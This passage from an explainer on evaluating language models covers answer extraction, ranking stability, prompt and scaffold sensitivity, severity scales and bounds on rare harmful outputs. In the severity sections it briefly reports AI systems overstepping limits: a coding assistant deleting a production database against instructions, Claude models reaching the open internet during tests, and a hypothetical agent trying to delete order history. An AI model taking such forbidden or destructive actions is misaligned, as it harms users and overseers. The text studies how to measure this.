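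An update to the extractor can therefore look like an improvement in the model. Suppose a new version recovers right answers from 15 of the 25 unreadable outputs in the worked example. The score rises from 66% to 69% on the same outputs. If the team had switched to a new model the same week, they would probably have credited the new model with the gain. To separate the two changes, they can run the new extractor on the old model's saved outputs, where any difference from the old score comes from the extractor.

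### Checking extraction by hand

A hand check should cover readable outputs as well as unreadable ones, because an extractor can also pick up the wrong answer, such as an option the model mentioned and then rejected. The person checking should write down the model's final answer before seeing the extracted answer, and should sample each model separately. If a random sample of n outputs contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 3 ÷ n, or about 3% for 100 outputs.

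*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) followed most of these steps for its Korean questions. The researchers improved the extractor, rescored every response, and read 10 of the remaining failures from each of 16 models. None of the 160 contained a valid final answer, and the rankings hardly changed. This is good evidence for the models as a group but weaker evidence for any one model, since finding no valid answers in 10 failures is compatible with an extractor error rate of up to 26% among that model's failures. A model with 15% of its outputs unreadable, the maximum in that study, could still be losing nearly 4 points to the extractor.

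*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 responses and found that its answer extractor succeeded on 98.7%, with false positives on 0.9%. The failures included contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens, and endless repetition. The paper calls these genuine model problems and gives that as a reason to exclude them from accuracy, but it is a better reason to count them as wrong. The choice makes little difference in this case because only 1.3% of outputs are affected.

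### Keeping more than two categories

An evaluator can avoid forcing every output into pass or fail by recording several categories and publishing the counts for each run. The 25 unreadable outputs might be spread over the runs like this:

| Run | Passed | Wrong | Unreadable | Score on all items | Score on readable items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 29 | 9 | 62% | 68.1% |
| 2 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 64% | 68.8% |
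| 3 | 66 | 29 | 5 | 66% | 69.5% |
| 4 | 68 | 29 | 3 | 68% | 70.1% |
| 5 | 70 | 29 | 1 | 70% | 70.7% |

Every run has 29 wrong answers, so the whole 8-point range comes from formatting. The standard deviation is 3.2 points across all items and 1.0 across only the readable ones. A developer who saw only the run scores might try to make the model's reasoning more consistent, even though stricter control of the output format could remove most of the variation.

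The same approach works for each item. If an item was wrong twice and unreadable three times, pass/fail scoring gives five identical failures and hides the fact that there are two different problems to fix. Using more categories leaves fewer outputs in each, so with five runs it is usually enough to separate passes, wrong answers, refusals and other unscorable outputs.

To get one number from several categories, the evaluator has to give each category a value. A medical service might prefer a refusal to a wrong answer, and so score a correct answer 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. These values are a judgement about how good or bad each outcome is, so the evaluator should set them before seeing the results and publish the count for each category so that readers can apply their own values. At least one Bayesian ranking method can use such categories directly (see "Whether the ranking of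 models holds up").

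## Whether the ranking of models holds up

Many readers care more about which model came first than about a model's exact score. A ranking can pass one of three separate tests and fail another.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| The runs | Items and configuration | Whether a rerun would give the same order |
| The items | Configuration | Whether a similar set of questions would give the same order |
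| Prompt wording, temperature, surrounding software or judge | Items | Whether another evaluator with the same questions would get the same order |

The second and third tests also need new runs, so random variation between runs affects all three. Before concluding that a prompt changed the ranking, an evaluator needs to know how often the ranking changes when the same setup is rerun.

### Statistics for rankings

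Suppose an evaluator scores five invented models with five wordings of the same prompt.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Mean | Ranks taken | Share of prompts in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 70 | 71 | 66 | 73 | 70.4 | 1–3 | 60% |
| B | 70 | 71 | 69 | 69 | 70 | 69.8 | 1–2 | 40% |
| C | 64 | 63 | 66 | 67 | 65 | 65.0 | 2–3 | 0% |
| D | 58 | 57 | 56 | 60 | 61 | 58.4 | 4–5 | 0% |
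| E | 55 | 58 | 54 | 57 | 56 | 56.0 | 4–5 | 0% |

*Kendall's tau* (τ) measures how far two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the two in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − inverted pairs) ÷ all pairs

The models rank A, B, C, D, E under prompt 1 and B, A, C, E, D under prompt 2. Two of the 10 pairs of models (A and B, D and E) are inverted, so Kendall's τ is (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Without ties, τ equals 1 minus twice the share of inverted pairs. That share, 20% here, is easier to explain to readers than τ.

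Tau doesn't show where in the list the swaps occur. Prompt 4 gives B, C, A, D, E, which also has a τ of 0.6 with prompt 1, but A has dropped from first to third. The order A, C, B, E, D would also give 0.6, with A still first. Tau also doesn't account for the gaps between scores, so a swap between two nearly tied models counts as much as any other. For example, *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts and found an average τ of 0.615 on individual metrics, which means that about 19% of pairs were inverted. On the overall score, some models moved by up to seven places. But the large moves were in the middle of the list, where a change of 0.01 to 0.02 in the score could move a model several places, and the top and bottom groups stayed apart.

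The last two columns of the table show some of what tau leaves out. Either A or B ranks first on every prompt, and D and E are always in the bottom two. The range of ranks widens as the evaluator adds prompts, just as the range of run scores widens with more runs. Evaluators who resample the data thousands of times therefore usually report the middle 95% of each model's ranks instead of the full range. The share of first places is very imprecise with five prompts. A ranks first on three of the five, and the 95% Wilson interval for that share runs from 23% to 88%.

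### New runs of the same configuration

Suppose one model's true lead over another is 2 points, and each run has a standard deviation (SD) of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found for coding agents. The difference between two single runs then has an SD of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, and the weaker model scores higher 17% of the time. If the evaluator averages five runs of each model, the SD of the difference falls to 0.95 points, and the weaker model scores higher only about 2% of the time.

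Those figures assume a true lead of 2 points, but in practice the true lead is unknown. If 2 points is only the observed lead, and nothing else is known about the models, a repeat of the experiment has about a 25% chance of reversing it with single runs and about a 7% chance with five-run means. These percentages account for noise in the first measurement as well as in the repeat.

A single run of each model is less likely to put a long list in the right order than a pair. If ten models had true scores spaced 2 points apart and the same run SD, a single run of each would invert about 1.8 of the 45 pairs on average. The average τ would be 0.92, but the complete order would be right less than one time in five.

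In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran 11 reasoning models up to 80 times on each of four maths competitions and used the ranking by 80-run average as the reference. They then resampled the runs and recorded how many it took for the ranking to match the reference and keep matching it.

| Competition | Runs needed on average, ranking by mean | Runs needed on average, ranking by best pass@k |
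|---|---|---|
| BrUMO 2025 | 27.1 | 48.5 |
| HMMT 2025 | 44.2 | 69.5 |

On AIME 2025, 80 runs were not enough to settle the order of the models, even when they were ranked by mean score. When the researchers extended the list to 20 models, none of the four competitions produced a settled order. Most of the difficulty comes from pairs of models with similar accuracy. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% came out in the right order only 84% of the time after 80 runs, and reaching 95% took about 200 runs.

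The comparison is not entirely fair to pass@k, because the rankings are checked against the order of the means. Pass@k measures something different and may have a different true order, as in Thinkingbox-Bench, where GPT-5.4 has a higher mean than GPT-6 Astra but passes far fewer tasks on all 20 attempts. A pass@k ranking may therefore be stable even if it never matches the order of the means. In the simulation, though, all the methods had the same final order and pass@k still took longer to reach it, so it is a wasteful way to rank models by mean accuracy.

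The method can also use the category values from the previous section, and it gives the average value with its uncertainty. In the competition data, the leading model stayed first under every set of values that Hariri and colleagues selected, but some mid-ranked models changed places, for instance when the values penalised confident errors.

Most evaluators don't have the budget for 80 runs. In a follow-up, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) tested many ranking methods on 20 models. With a single run, the best methods produced rankings that had a τ of about 0.86 with the 80-run ranking. Adding a run that always takes the most probable token made single-run rankings 16% to 52% less variable, but it biased them when a model did relatively better or worse with that setting than with ordinary sampling.

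### What a few repeats can settle

Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, worked on a more typical scale. They ran eight models three times on 105 maths problems, in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. In 10 of 12 cases, the order from a single run differed from the three-run order for at least one pair of models. (The paper doesn't explain the 12 clearly, but four settings with three runs each would give that number.)

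One inverted pair out of 28 is a low threshold for disagreement, since it still leaves a τ of 0.93. However, each single run was part of the three-run result it was compared with, so a fresh run would probably have disagreed more. The paper advises two runs as a good default because they remove about 83% of the inversions, but the same overlap weakens this advice, since any two of the three runs make up most of the three-run result.

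Some models swapped ranks, but no verdict on statistical significance changed between one run and three. The swaps presumably involved models whose scores did not differ significantly. An evaluator who had reported those models as tied after one run would not have needed to correct the ranking.

### A rule for declaring ties

Hariri and colleagues suggest declaring no winner while the two models' intervals overlap. If both models have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 2 × 1.96 = 3.9 standard errors apart, whereas an ordinary 5% test of the difference requires only 1.96 × √2 = 2.8 standard errors. With the overlap rule, chance would produce a winner between two equally good models about once in 180 comparisons instead of once in 20, but many real differences count as ties.

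The rule also ignores pairing. This doesn't matter for intervals that hold the items fixed, as theirs do, because one model's run noise is independent of the other's. But it makes the rule much too strict for intervals that account for new items. The two example models that scored 66% and 73% have standard errors of 3.8 and 4.0 points, so their intervals would overlap until the gap reached 15.4 points, even though the 7-point lead was significant in the paired comparison.

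The paper's tables use a looser rule than the 5% test. They separate two neighbouring models when the difference between them exceeds 1.645 times the standard error of that difference, or 2.3 in the units above. With this rule, two equal models would produce a false winner 10% of the time. The tables also compare each model only with the next one down. Five models share fifth place on AIME 2025 because each is close to its neighbour, although the first and last might well differ.

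### New items

The competition data give a rough idea of how new items affect a ranking. Hariri and colleagues publish the order of 20 models on each competition after 80 runs, when little run noise remains. The τ calculated from these orders is 0.84 between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, so changing the year's problems disturbed the order about as much as cutting 80 runs to one. Between AIME 2025 and BrUMO 2025, τ is 0.63. The top two models were the same in all four competitions, but the model in third place on AIME 2025 came eleventh on BrUMO 2025. More runs could not have prevented these changes, some of which may reflect real differences in what the competitions test.

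An evaluator with only one set of items can resample it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) uses a bootstrap that scores every model on the same random draw of prompts and re-ranks them each time. Its "rank held" column gives the share of resamples in which each model keeps its published rank. Scoring all models on the same draw is essential because it preserves the pairing. With shared draws, the example model at 73% would stay ahead of the one at 66% in about 99.9% of resamples. If each model had its own draw, it would stay ahead in about 90%.

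Real leaderboards often fail this test at the top. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used public results from SWE-bench Verified, where the two leading agents had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. It compared each of the top 30 entries with the next one down using *McNemar's test*, a paired test that counts only the tasks that exactly one of the two solved. If the two agents are equally good, those tasks should split roughly evenly. A typical pair had 61 such tasks, split 31 to 30. With 61 tasks, the split would have to be about 39 to 22 to be significant, and none of the 29 pairs showed a significant difference.

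The same test can find differences when they exist. It separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on a larger version of the benchmark with 2,294 tasks, where scores ran from 0.2% to 52.6%. On Verified, the top ten entries all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed another 51, so only the remaining 164 could be used to distinguish any of them.

Liu and colleagues suggest publishing tiers instead of ranks. The top entry leads the first tier, and going down the ranking, a new tier starts at the first entry that differs significantly from the current tier's leader. This gives tiers of 8, 12 and 10 entries, or only two tiers, of 19 and 11, after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Entries in the same tier are not necessarily equal, but the comparisons found no significant difference between any of them and the tier's leader.

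The correction matters because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models. Twenty equally good models form 190 pairs, and a 5% test would wrongly separate about 10 of them. If the true standard errors were one and a half times the reported ones, it would wrongly separate about 36. The overdispersion that Buran and Čadek found, if left uncorrected, can therefore make a long leaderboard appear to contain many more distinct ranks than it does.

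### New prompts

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed benchmark questions in 15 ways that should not affect the right answer, such as adding typos, paraphrasing, and putting five blank lines before and after the prompt. A language model checked a sample of the changes most likely to alter the meaning and judged that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. On individual tests, a single kind of change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

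They measured the size of the effect with *Spearman's rank correlation*, which, unlike tau, falls more for one long move in the ranking than for several short ones. With six models, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94. Without solved examples in the prompt, the average correlation ranged from 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation to 0.63 for the blank lines.

The order was much steadier on the average over six multiple-choice tests. Of the 15 changes, 9 left the order of the six models unchanged and 6 each swapped two adjacent models, as calculated from the published averages without solved examples. One of those swaps changed which model came first, because adding five spaces on each side of the prompt lowered Qwen3 32B's average by 5.4 points but did not lower Qwen3 8B's.

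The 63% includes run noise, because Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once. They acknowledge that this makes their estimate of prompt sensitivity an upper bound. A second run of the unchanged questions would have shown how often run noise alone reorders the models. Some of the prompt changes are also harsher than most real use. For example, the default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of containing a typo.

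### How many prompts to use

The obvious remedy is to average over several prompts. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose a way to decide how many:

1. Choose an acceptable error and a confidence level. They suggest 1 percentage point and 90%.
2. Define the set of acceptable variants, for example different instructions, answer labels and spacing.
3. Run one cheap reference model on 100 random variants. For each smaller number n, draw many subsets of n variants and see how far their averages fall from the average of all 100. Take the smallest n that keeps the error within the limit.
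4. Run every model on n random variants and publish the distribution of scores.

If the reference model's score has an SD of 3 points across variants, the usual formula gives (1.96 × 3 ÷ 1)², or about 35 variants. The recipe would give about 26, because it draws the subsets from the same 100 variants it compares them with. (The multiplier is 1.96, as for 95% confidence, because the recipe excludes the largest 5% of the errors.) The recipe also requires the variance of the scores to be accurate to 0.01, but this has almost no effect, because an SD of 3 points is a variance of only 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1.

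A larger problem for rankings is that the recipe controls the error in one model's average, but a ranking depends on the differences between models. A prompt that raises every model's score by 3 points doesn't change the order. Evaluators should therefore give all models the same variants and look at how the lead varies. In the table of five models, A's lead over B is 2, −1, 2, −3 and 3 points, with a mean of 0.6 and an SD of 2.5. By the usual power formula, confirming a lead that small would take about 137 prompts, so it is sensible to call A and B tied.

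Lior and colleagues ran five models from 2024 and 2025 this way and found that the score distributions often overlapped, so there was no definite winner. An evaluator could have supported more than one ranking by choosing a different prompt. But overlapping distributions don't prove that the average scores are tied, and if the models' scores rise and fall together across prompts, the models may rank in the same order on every prompt.

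### New software, temperatures and judges

For agents, the largest change of configuration is usually the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 attempts from nine agent benchmarks, along with a second collection of 13. It estimated the *reliability* of each ranking, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when the real differences between models are large relative to everything else that could change the order. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves, which treated the scaffold as incidental.

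More tasks would hardly help. Some models suit some scaffolds better than others, and adding tasks doesn't average this out. With unlimited tasks, reliability can't exceed:

variance between models ÷ (variance between models + variance from model–scaffold fit ÷ number of scaffolds)

If the two variances are equal, the limit on reliability is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.91 with ten. In the data, adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. Most of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so the estimates for each benchmark are rough.

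Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in older SWE-bench entries. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by 15.1 points from one scaffold to another. Different teams submitted those entries at different times, so the scaffold may not be the only cause.

Tests of newer models in which one team controlled the scaffolds give less cause for concern about rankings. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and concluded that the scaffold mainly changed the cost. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models attempted 58 chains of coding tasks in a simple scaffold and three alternatives. No alternative clearly raised any model's score, and in five of the twelve comparisons the alternative clearly lowered it. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 tied at 75.5% in a shared scaffold but scored 73.6% and 69.8%,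 respectively, in their makers' own scaffolds. That gap is six passes out of 159 and could easily be noise.

Temperature can change the ranking if it affects one model more than another. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, setting DeepSWE-preview's temperature to 0 on one scaffold lowered its average below the worst run of Qwen3-32B at its recommended temperature.

When a language model does the scoring, its instructions are part of the configuration too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with five wordings of the same instructions. In some settings, changing the wording reversed the order of the models being judged. Run noise is unlikely to be the main reason, because five repeats with the same wording gave identical verdicts about 90% of the time. The five different wordings gave identical verdicts 32% of the time for yes/no judgements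 and 14% of the time for graded ones.

### When one configuration is enough

Most of this does not concern a company that has already chosen its prompt, scaffold and settings and tests the models itself, since it only needs to know which model is best in that configuration. It can skip the third test and spend its budget on more items and runs. The high reliability that Hardy and colleagues found for fixed combinations supports this. However, a ranking can be reliable overall but unreliable among the top models. Liu and colleagues calculated a different measure of reliability for SWE-bench Verified and got 0.994 over all 134 entries but 0.475 over the top ten, which are the ones a buyer would choose between.

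The objection fails if the company relies on somebody else's leaderboard, because that ranking holds for the leaderboard's configuration and the company is about to use a different one. It then needs to know how often the ranking stays the same when the configuration changes. Testing the models in several configurations gives some idea of this, but adding runs in a single configuration does not.

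Even a company's own configuration may be less fixed than it seems. If customers write the requests, the test should include typos and odd phrasing in realistic proportions. If the company developed its prompt while using one model, the prompt may favour that model. A company willing to rewrite its prompt for whichever model it buys should tune a prompt for each model, with equal effort, and then compare the models on items not used in the tuning.

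## How bad the worst output is

Nearly all the statistics so far give every failure the same weight, but some failures are much more serious than others. For example, Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

An attempt that passes can also be harmful. A customer-service agent may book the right flight but also show the customer somebody else's address. If the test checks only the booking, the attempt passes. An evaluator who cares about harm therefore has to grade every output for severity, including the passes.

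Partial credit doesn't solve this, because a half-right answer can do more damage than no answer. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own test, in which agents download trade records from an unreliable service and submit a cleaned set. The original scorer gave 0.648 to an empty file and 0.987 to a set of invented records, the same score it gave the correct records. The invented records scored higher than the empty file even though they are more harmful, since somebody might rely on them, whereas an empty file is obviously useless.

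### Building a severity scale

A severity scale sorts outputs into a few levels by the damage they do. An online shop testing a customer-service agent might use this one:

| Weight | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No harm beyond a wasted attempt | The agent says it can't find the order |
| 1 | A small cost that the customer can put right | It gives the wrong delivery date |
| 3 | A loss of money, or work for staff to undo | It refunds the wrong amount |
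| 10 | Lasting harm, or harm to someone outside the conversation | It sends one customer's address to another |

Each level needs a definition and examples, or graders will apply it differently. Graders also need a rule for outputs with several problems. Rabanser and colleagues use the worst one, so that a string of minor errors can't outweigh a single severe one. Another rule should cover harmful attempts that fail. If an agent tries to delete the order history but lacks permission, it does no damage, though it could on a system with looser permissions. The simplest solution is to grade what the agent tried to do and record separately whether it succeeded.

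The weights are value judgements. A weight of 10 implies that one leaked address is as bad as ten wrong delivery dates, and many people would choose a much higher weight. As with the values for refusals and wrong answers, the evaluator should fix the weights in advance and publish the counts.

Some tests weight the questions instead. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a committee of clinicians and technical specialists agreed on weights from 1 to 5 over three rounds of consultation. An error on a life-threatening emergency counts for up to five times as much as one on routine advice. This is useful for measuring performance where the stakes are high, and the six models in the study scored 13.3% lower on average in high-risk scenarios. But two wrong answers to the same question get the same weight, even if one sends the patient to a doctor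 and the other recommends a fatal dose.

### Who should check the grades

With thousands of outputs, a language model usually has to do the first round of grading. People should then review every output it places in the top severity levels, which is practical because there are few of them. This review catches false alarms but not severe outputs that the model graded as harmless.

Such misses can be common. Gautam and colleagues compared small local judges with GPT-5 at grading conversations on a five-level scale. They counted how often a judge gave a "low" or "pass" grade to a conversation that GPT-5 had graded "critical" or "high". A judge with 4 billion parameters did so 44% of the time, and two larger ones, with 35 and 122 billion, did so about 10% of the time. GPT-5 disagreed with its own earlier grades in this way 4% of the time. These figures measure agreement with a stronger model,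 which may not match agreement with people.

People should therefore also read a random sample of the outputs graded harmless. Suppose the judge grades 480 of 500 outputs harmless, and a reviewer reads 100 of those and finds nothing severe. There could still be about a dozen severe outputs among the 480. If the reviewer does find a severe output, the judge's grades aren't safe to use without wider review.

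### Mean, tail mean and maximum

Suppose reviewers grade the 500 outputs of the worked example on the shop's scale.

| Weight | Outputs | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 500 | 37 |

At least 150 of the 170 failures were harmless, since only 20 outputs did any harm. Three statistics summarise the rest:

mean severity = 37 ÷ 500 = 0.074

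mean of the worst 1% = (10 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 5 = 4.4

maximum = 10

The mean is useful for estimating total harm if the weights are realistic, but you can't infer much from it about how bad the worst outputs are. A second model with 463 harmless outputs and 37 of weight 1 would also have a mean of 0.074, but its tail mean and maximum would both be 1.

Gautam and colleagues report a *critical rate*, the share of scenarios with the most severe grade, alongside the mean. Their scale runs from 0 for the worst failure to 4 for the safest response, and they convert the mean to a score out of 100. On eight scenarios, a model that gets a 3 every time scores 75. A model that gets six 4s and two 0s also scores 75, but its critical rate is 25%. When they compared two models for use by a Norwegian public agency, which one was safer depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk.

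The *tail mean* is the average over a fixed share of outputs, such as the worst 1%. Finance researchers call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It uses more of the data than the maximum does, but in a small sample it can still depend heavily on one output. If the output of weight 10 had been harmless, the tail mean would have fallen from 4.4 to 2.6. With 100 outputs, the worst 1% is a single output, so the tail mean equals the maximum. Zhang and colleagues use the worst 20%, which is more practical for small tests.

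In their repaired test, a number called a seed determines which faults the simulated service produces, and scores range from 0 to 1. GPT-4o had the fifth-highest mean score of the eight models, but it scored 0.00 on at least one seed. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. A company that needs usable data every time would learn more from these minimums than from the ranking by mean.

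### Why the maximum depends on the sample size

Like the range of run scores, the maximum can only rise or stay the same as the evaluator adds outputs. If a severe output has a probability of 1 in 1,000 on each attempt, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Outputs | Chance of at least one severe output |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
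| 5,000 | 99% |

A developer who tests a model 500 times will probably report no failures, while one who tests the same model 5,000 times will almost certainly report at least one. Comparing their maximums would favor the developer who tested less. A report should always give the number of outputs along with the maximum, and models being compared should get the same number of attempts at the same items.

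Even then, one severe output is weak evidence of a difference between models. The 95% Wilson interval for 1 event in 500 is about 0.04% to 1.1%. Another model with no severe outputs in 500 could easily have the same underlying rate.

### The expected worst of several attempts

The maximum describes the whole test, so measuring how bad the output gets when a user repeats one request requires a statistic for each item. The *worst-of-k* score is the expected lowest score among k attempts, averaged over items. It extends pass^k to graded scores. If every score is 0 or 1, the lowest of k scores is 1 only when all k attempts pass, so the two measures are the same.

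Suppose five attempts at one item score 20, 60, 70, 80 and 90 out of 100, with a mean of 64. There are ten ways to choose three of the five:

| Lowest score in the three | Number of choices | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 120 |
| 60 | 3 | 180 |
| 70 | 1 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 370 |

The expected worst of three is 370 ÷ 10 = 37. In general, the evaluator sorts the n scores from highest to lowest and calls the score in position r x(r). Then:

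worst-of-k = sum of x(r) × C(r − 1, k − 1) ÷ C(n, k), for r from k to n

The score in position r is the lowest of the chosen k when the other k − 1 all come from the r − 1 positions above it, which can happen in C(r − 1, k − 1) ways. In *CausalDS*, Leban and colleagues use the same formula for losses, where higher is worse, so they sort from lowest to highest. Sorting ordinary scores that way gives the expected best of k instead, which is 85 here.

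Leban and colleagues gave three models ten attempts at each of 45 data-analysis tasks. On tasks that asked for a single number, the best of several attempts had a very small error for all three models, while the worst had an error about ten times as large. A minority of attempts caused most of the error.

In the three complete runs of their harder exam, models had to give a 95% interval for an effect on each of 59 tasks, and the loss penalised intervals that missed the true value. GPT-6 Astra's loss averaged 1.5 on its best attempt at each task and 121 on its worst, with an overall mean of 41.8. Those figures imply an average of about 2.4 for the middle attempt, so a few disastrous intervals produced nearly all of the mean. The main leaderboard caps each interval's loss at 10 so that such cases don't dominate the ranking. The cap is sensible for comparing typical performance, but it can give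 a bad interval and an absurd one the same loss, so the uncapped worst-of-k is worth publishing too.

These figures leave out missing answers, which have no numerical loss. Astra answered all 59 interval tasks in all three runs. GLM 5.3 has a far lower worst-of-3 loss of 2.4, but this covers only the 45 tasks it answered in every run. Some of the gap may therefore come from excluding hard tasks that GLM failed to answer. A severity scale avoids this problem by giving missing answers their own grade.

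In the clinical benchmark, Wang and colleagues had each model answer 60 cases ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost about two thirds of their score between k = 1 and k = 10. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 0.6–0.8 at small k to about 0.4, and the medical model MedGPT lost about a third of its score. The paper's first listed affiliation is Medlinker, which makes MedGPT. DeepSeek-R1 also graded all the answers, including its own.

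The paper treats a low worst-of-k score as a sign of instability, but a model that always answers badly will also score low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 0.1 at k = 10, but it had averaged less than 0.4 on each of the benchmark's 30 criteria. The drop from the mean to worst-of-k is a better guide to instability, though the worst-of-k score is more useful for judging risk. Judging errors also push worst-of-k down, because one answer the judge marks too harshly can become the minimum.

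### Compliance and harm

Rabanser and colleagues split safety into how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are. An LLM judge reads each record of the agent's work and checks it against rules for that test, such as verifying a customer's identity before opening an account. It also grades the severity of errors, and each violation gets a weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). The formulas are:

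compliance = share of tasks with no violation

harm score = 1 − average weight of the worst violation, counting only tasks with a violation

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Higher is safer for all three, so a high "harm score" means mild violations. The safety formula subtracts the average severity per task from 1, which makes it a mean with all the weaknesses described above. For example, it gives the same result for an agent that causes a catastrophe on 1% of tasks and one that commits a minor violation on 4%:

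| | Catastrophe on 1% of tasks | Minor violation on 4% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Harm score | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Safety | 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99 | 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99 |

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. They call violations a "tail phenomenon" and argue that averaging safety with other qualities would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. They recommend treating any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. The argument is right, but the table shows that it also applies to the safety score itself, so a hard constraint works better on the rate of high-severity violations than on that score.

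The harm score can also get worse when an agent improves. Suppose an agent commits four minor violations and one severe one in 100 tasks. The average weight is (4 × 0.25 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.4, so its harm score is 0.6. If the developer fixes the four minor violations, only the severe one remains and the harm score drops to 0. Readers should therefore always consider the harm score together with compliance.

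The conversion from grades to weights makes violations look milder than the judge's labels do. The judge scores errors from 0 to 10. Under its instructions, 3.5 to 5.5 is "medium" and 6 to 8 is "high", which includes exposing personal data. The conversion counts scores from 1.5 to 5.5 as low and scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. A leak of personal data scored 7 therefore counts as medium and gets half the maximum weight.

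Harm scores on that scale were generally high, which means most violations were low or moderate in severity. Recent frontier models broke the rules much less often than older ones. On the customer-service test, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models, and severe violations were rare. But the test has only 26 tasks with five runs each, so it could easily miss a severe violation that happens once in 200 attempts.

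### What zero severe outputs can prove

If none of the 500 outputs is severe, the best single estimate of the rate is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. To find an upper limit, look for the rate p at which a clean record would be just 5% likely:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) = 0.6%

At any higher rate, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%. The limit is roughly 3 ÷ n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the same shortcut used earlier for checking answer extraction.

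The limit still holds for the average rate on these 100 items even if some are riskier than others, because for a given average, uneven risk makes a clean record less likely. If two items each have a 10% risk, the chance of two clean attempts, one at each, is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If one has a 20% risk and the other has none, the average risk is still 10%, but the chance falls to 80%.

For new items, the limit is weaker. In the extreme case, an item either always triggers a severe output or never does. Four more runs on an item then add nothing to the first, and the evaluator has in effect made only 100 observations:

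(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 3.0%

This limit is valid no matter how the risk is distributed, because five clean runs on an item can't be more likely than a single clean run. The 500 clean outputs support the claims "below 0.6% on these items" and "below 3% on items like these". If the items came in 50 related pairs, the safe limit for new pairs would be about 6%. Extra runs on the same items lower the first limit, but only new items are sure to lower the second.

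Both calculations assume that the grader detects every severe output. If it misses 44% of them, as the smallest judge in the study by Gautam and colleagues did, it detects 56%, and the 0.6% limit rises to 0.6% ÷ 0.56, or about 1.1%.

Anthropic's search for rare incidents is a large-scale example of this. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned stored transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This would be strong evidence that such incidents were very rare in those transcripts if the review reliably caught every case, but finding all four known incidents is statistically compatible with a review that catches only about half.

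The large denominator also doesn't show that incidents were rare in the affected tests. All four incidents came from evaluations built by one partner, in which a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. To estimate how often incidents occur in that situation, an evaluator would have to divide by the number of attempts with that error.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

Ruling out a severe-output rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 outputs with no severe ones among them, even if every output comes from a separate item. After passing that test, a product that handles a million requests a day could still produce up to 100 severe outputs daily. Evaluators can learn about such rates in two main ways without testing at the scale of the product.

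The first is to test where trouble is likely. Suppose 2% of a shop's requests involve an angry customer demanding an exception, and the agent makes a severe mistake on 1 in 50 of them. An ordinary sample of 500 requests would contain about 10 such customers and would most likely show no severe mistake. A sample of 500 angry customers would show about 10. Multiplying by the share of requests gives their contribution to the overall rate:

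0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500 requests

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe this as a form of accelerated testing, which engineers have long used to make rare failures appear sooner. For AI systems, the added stress might be hostile inputs or deliberately injected errors. Estimating the failure rate in normal use requires multiplying the rate measured under stress by how often the stress occurs, which is often unknown.

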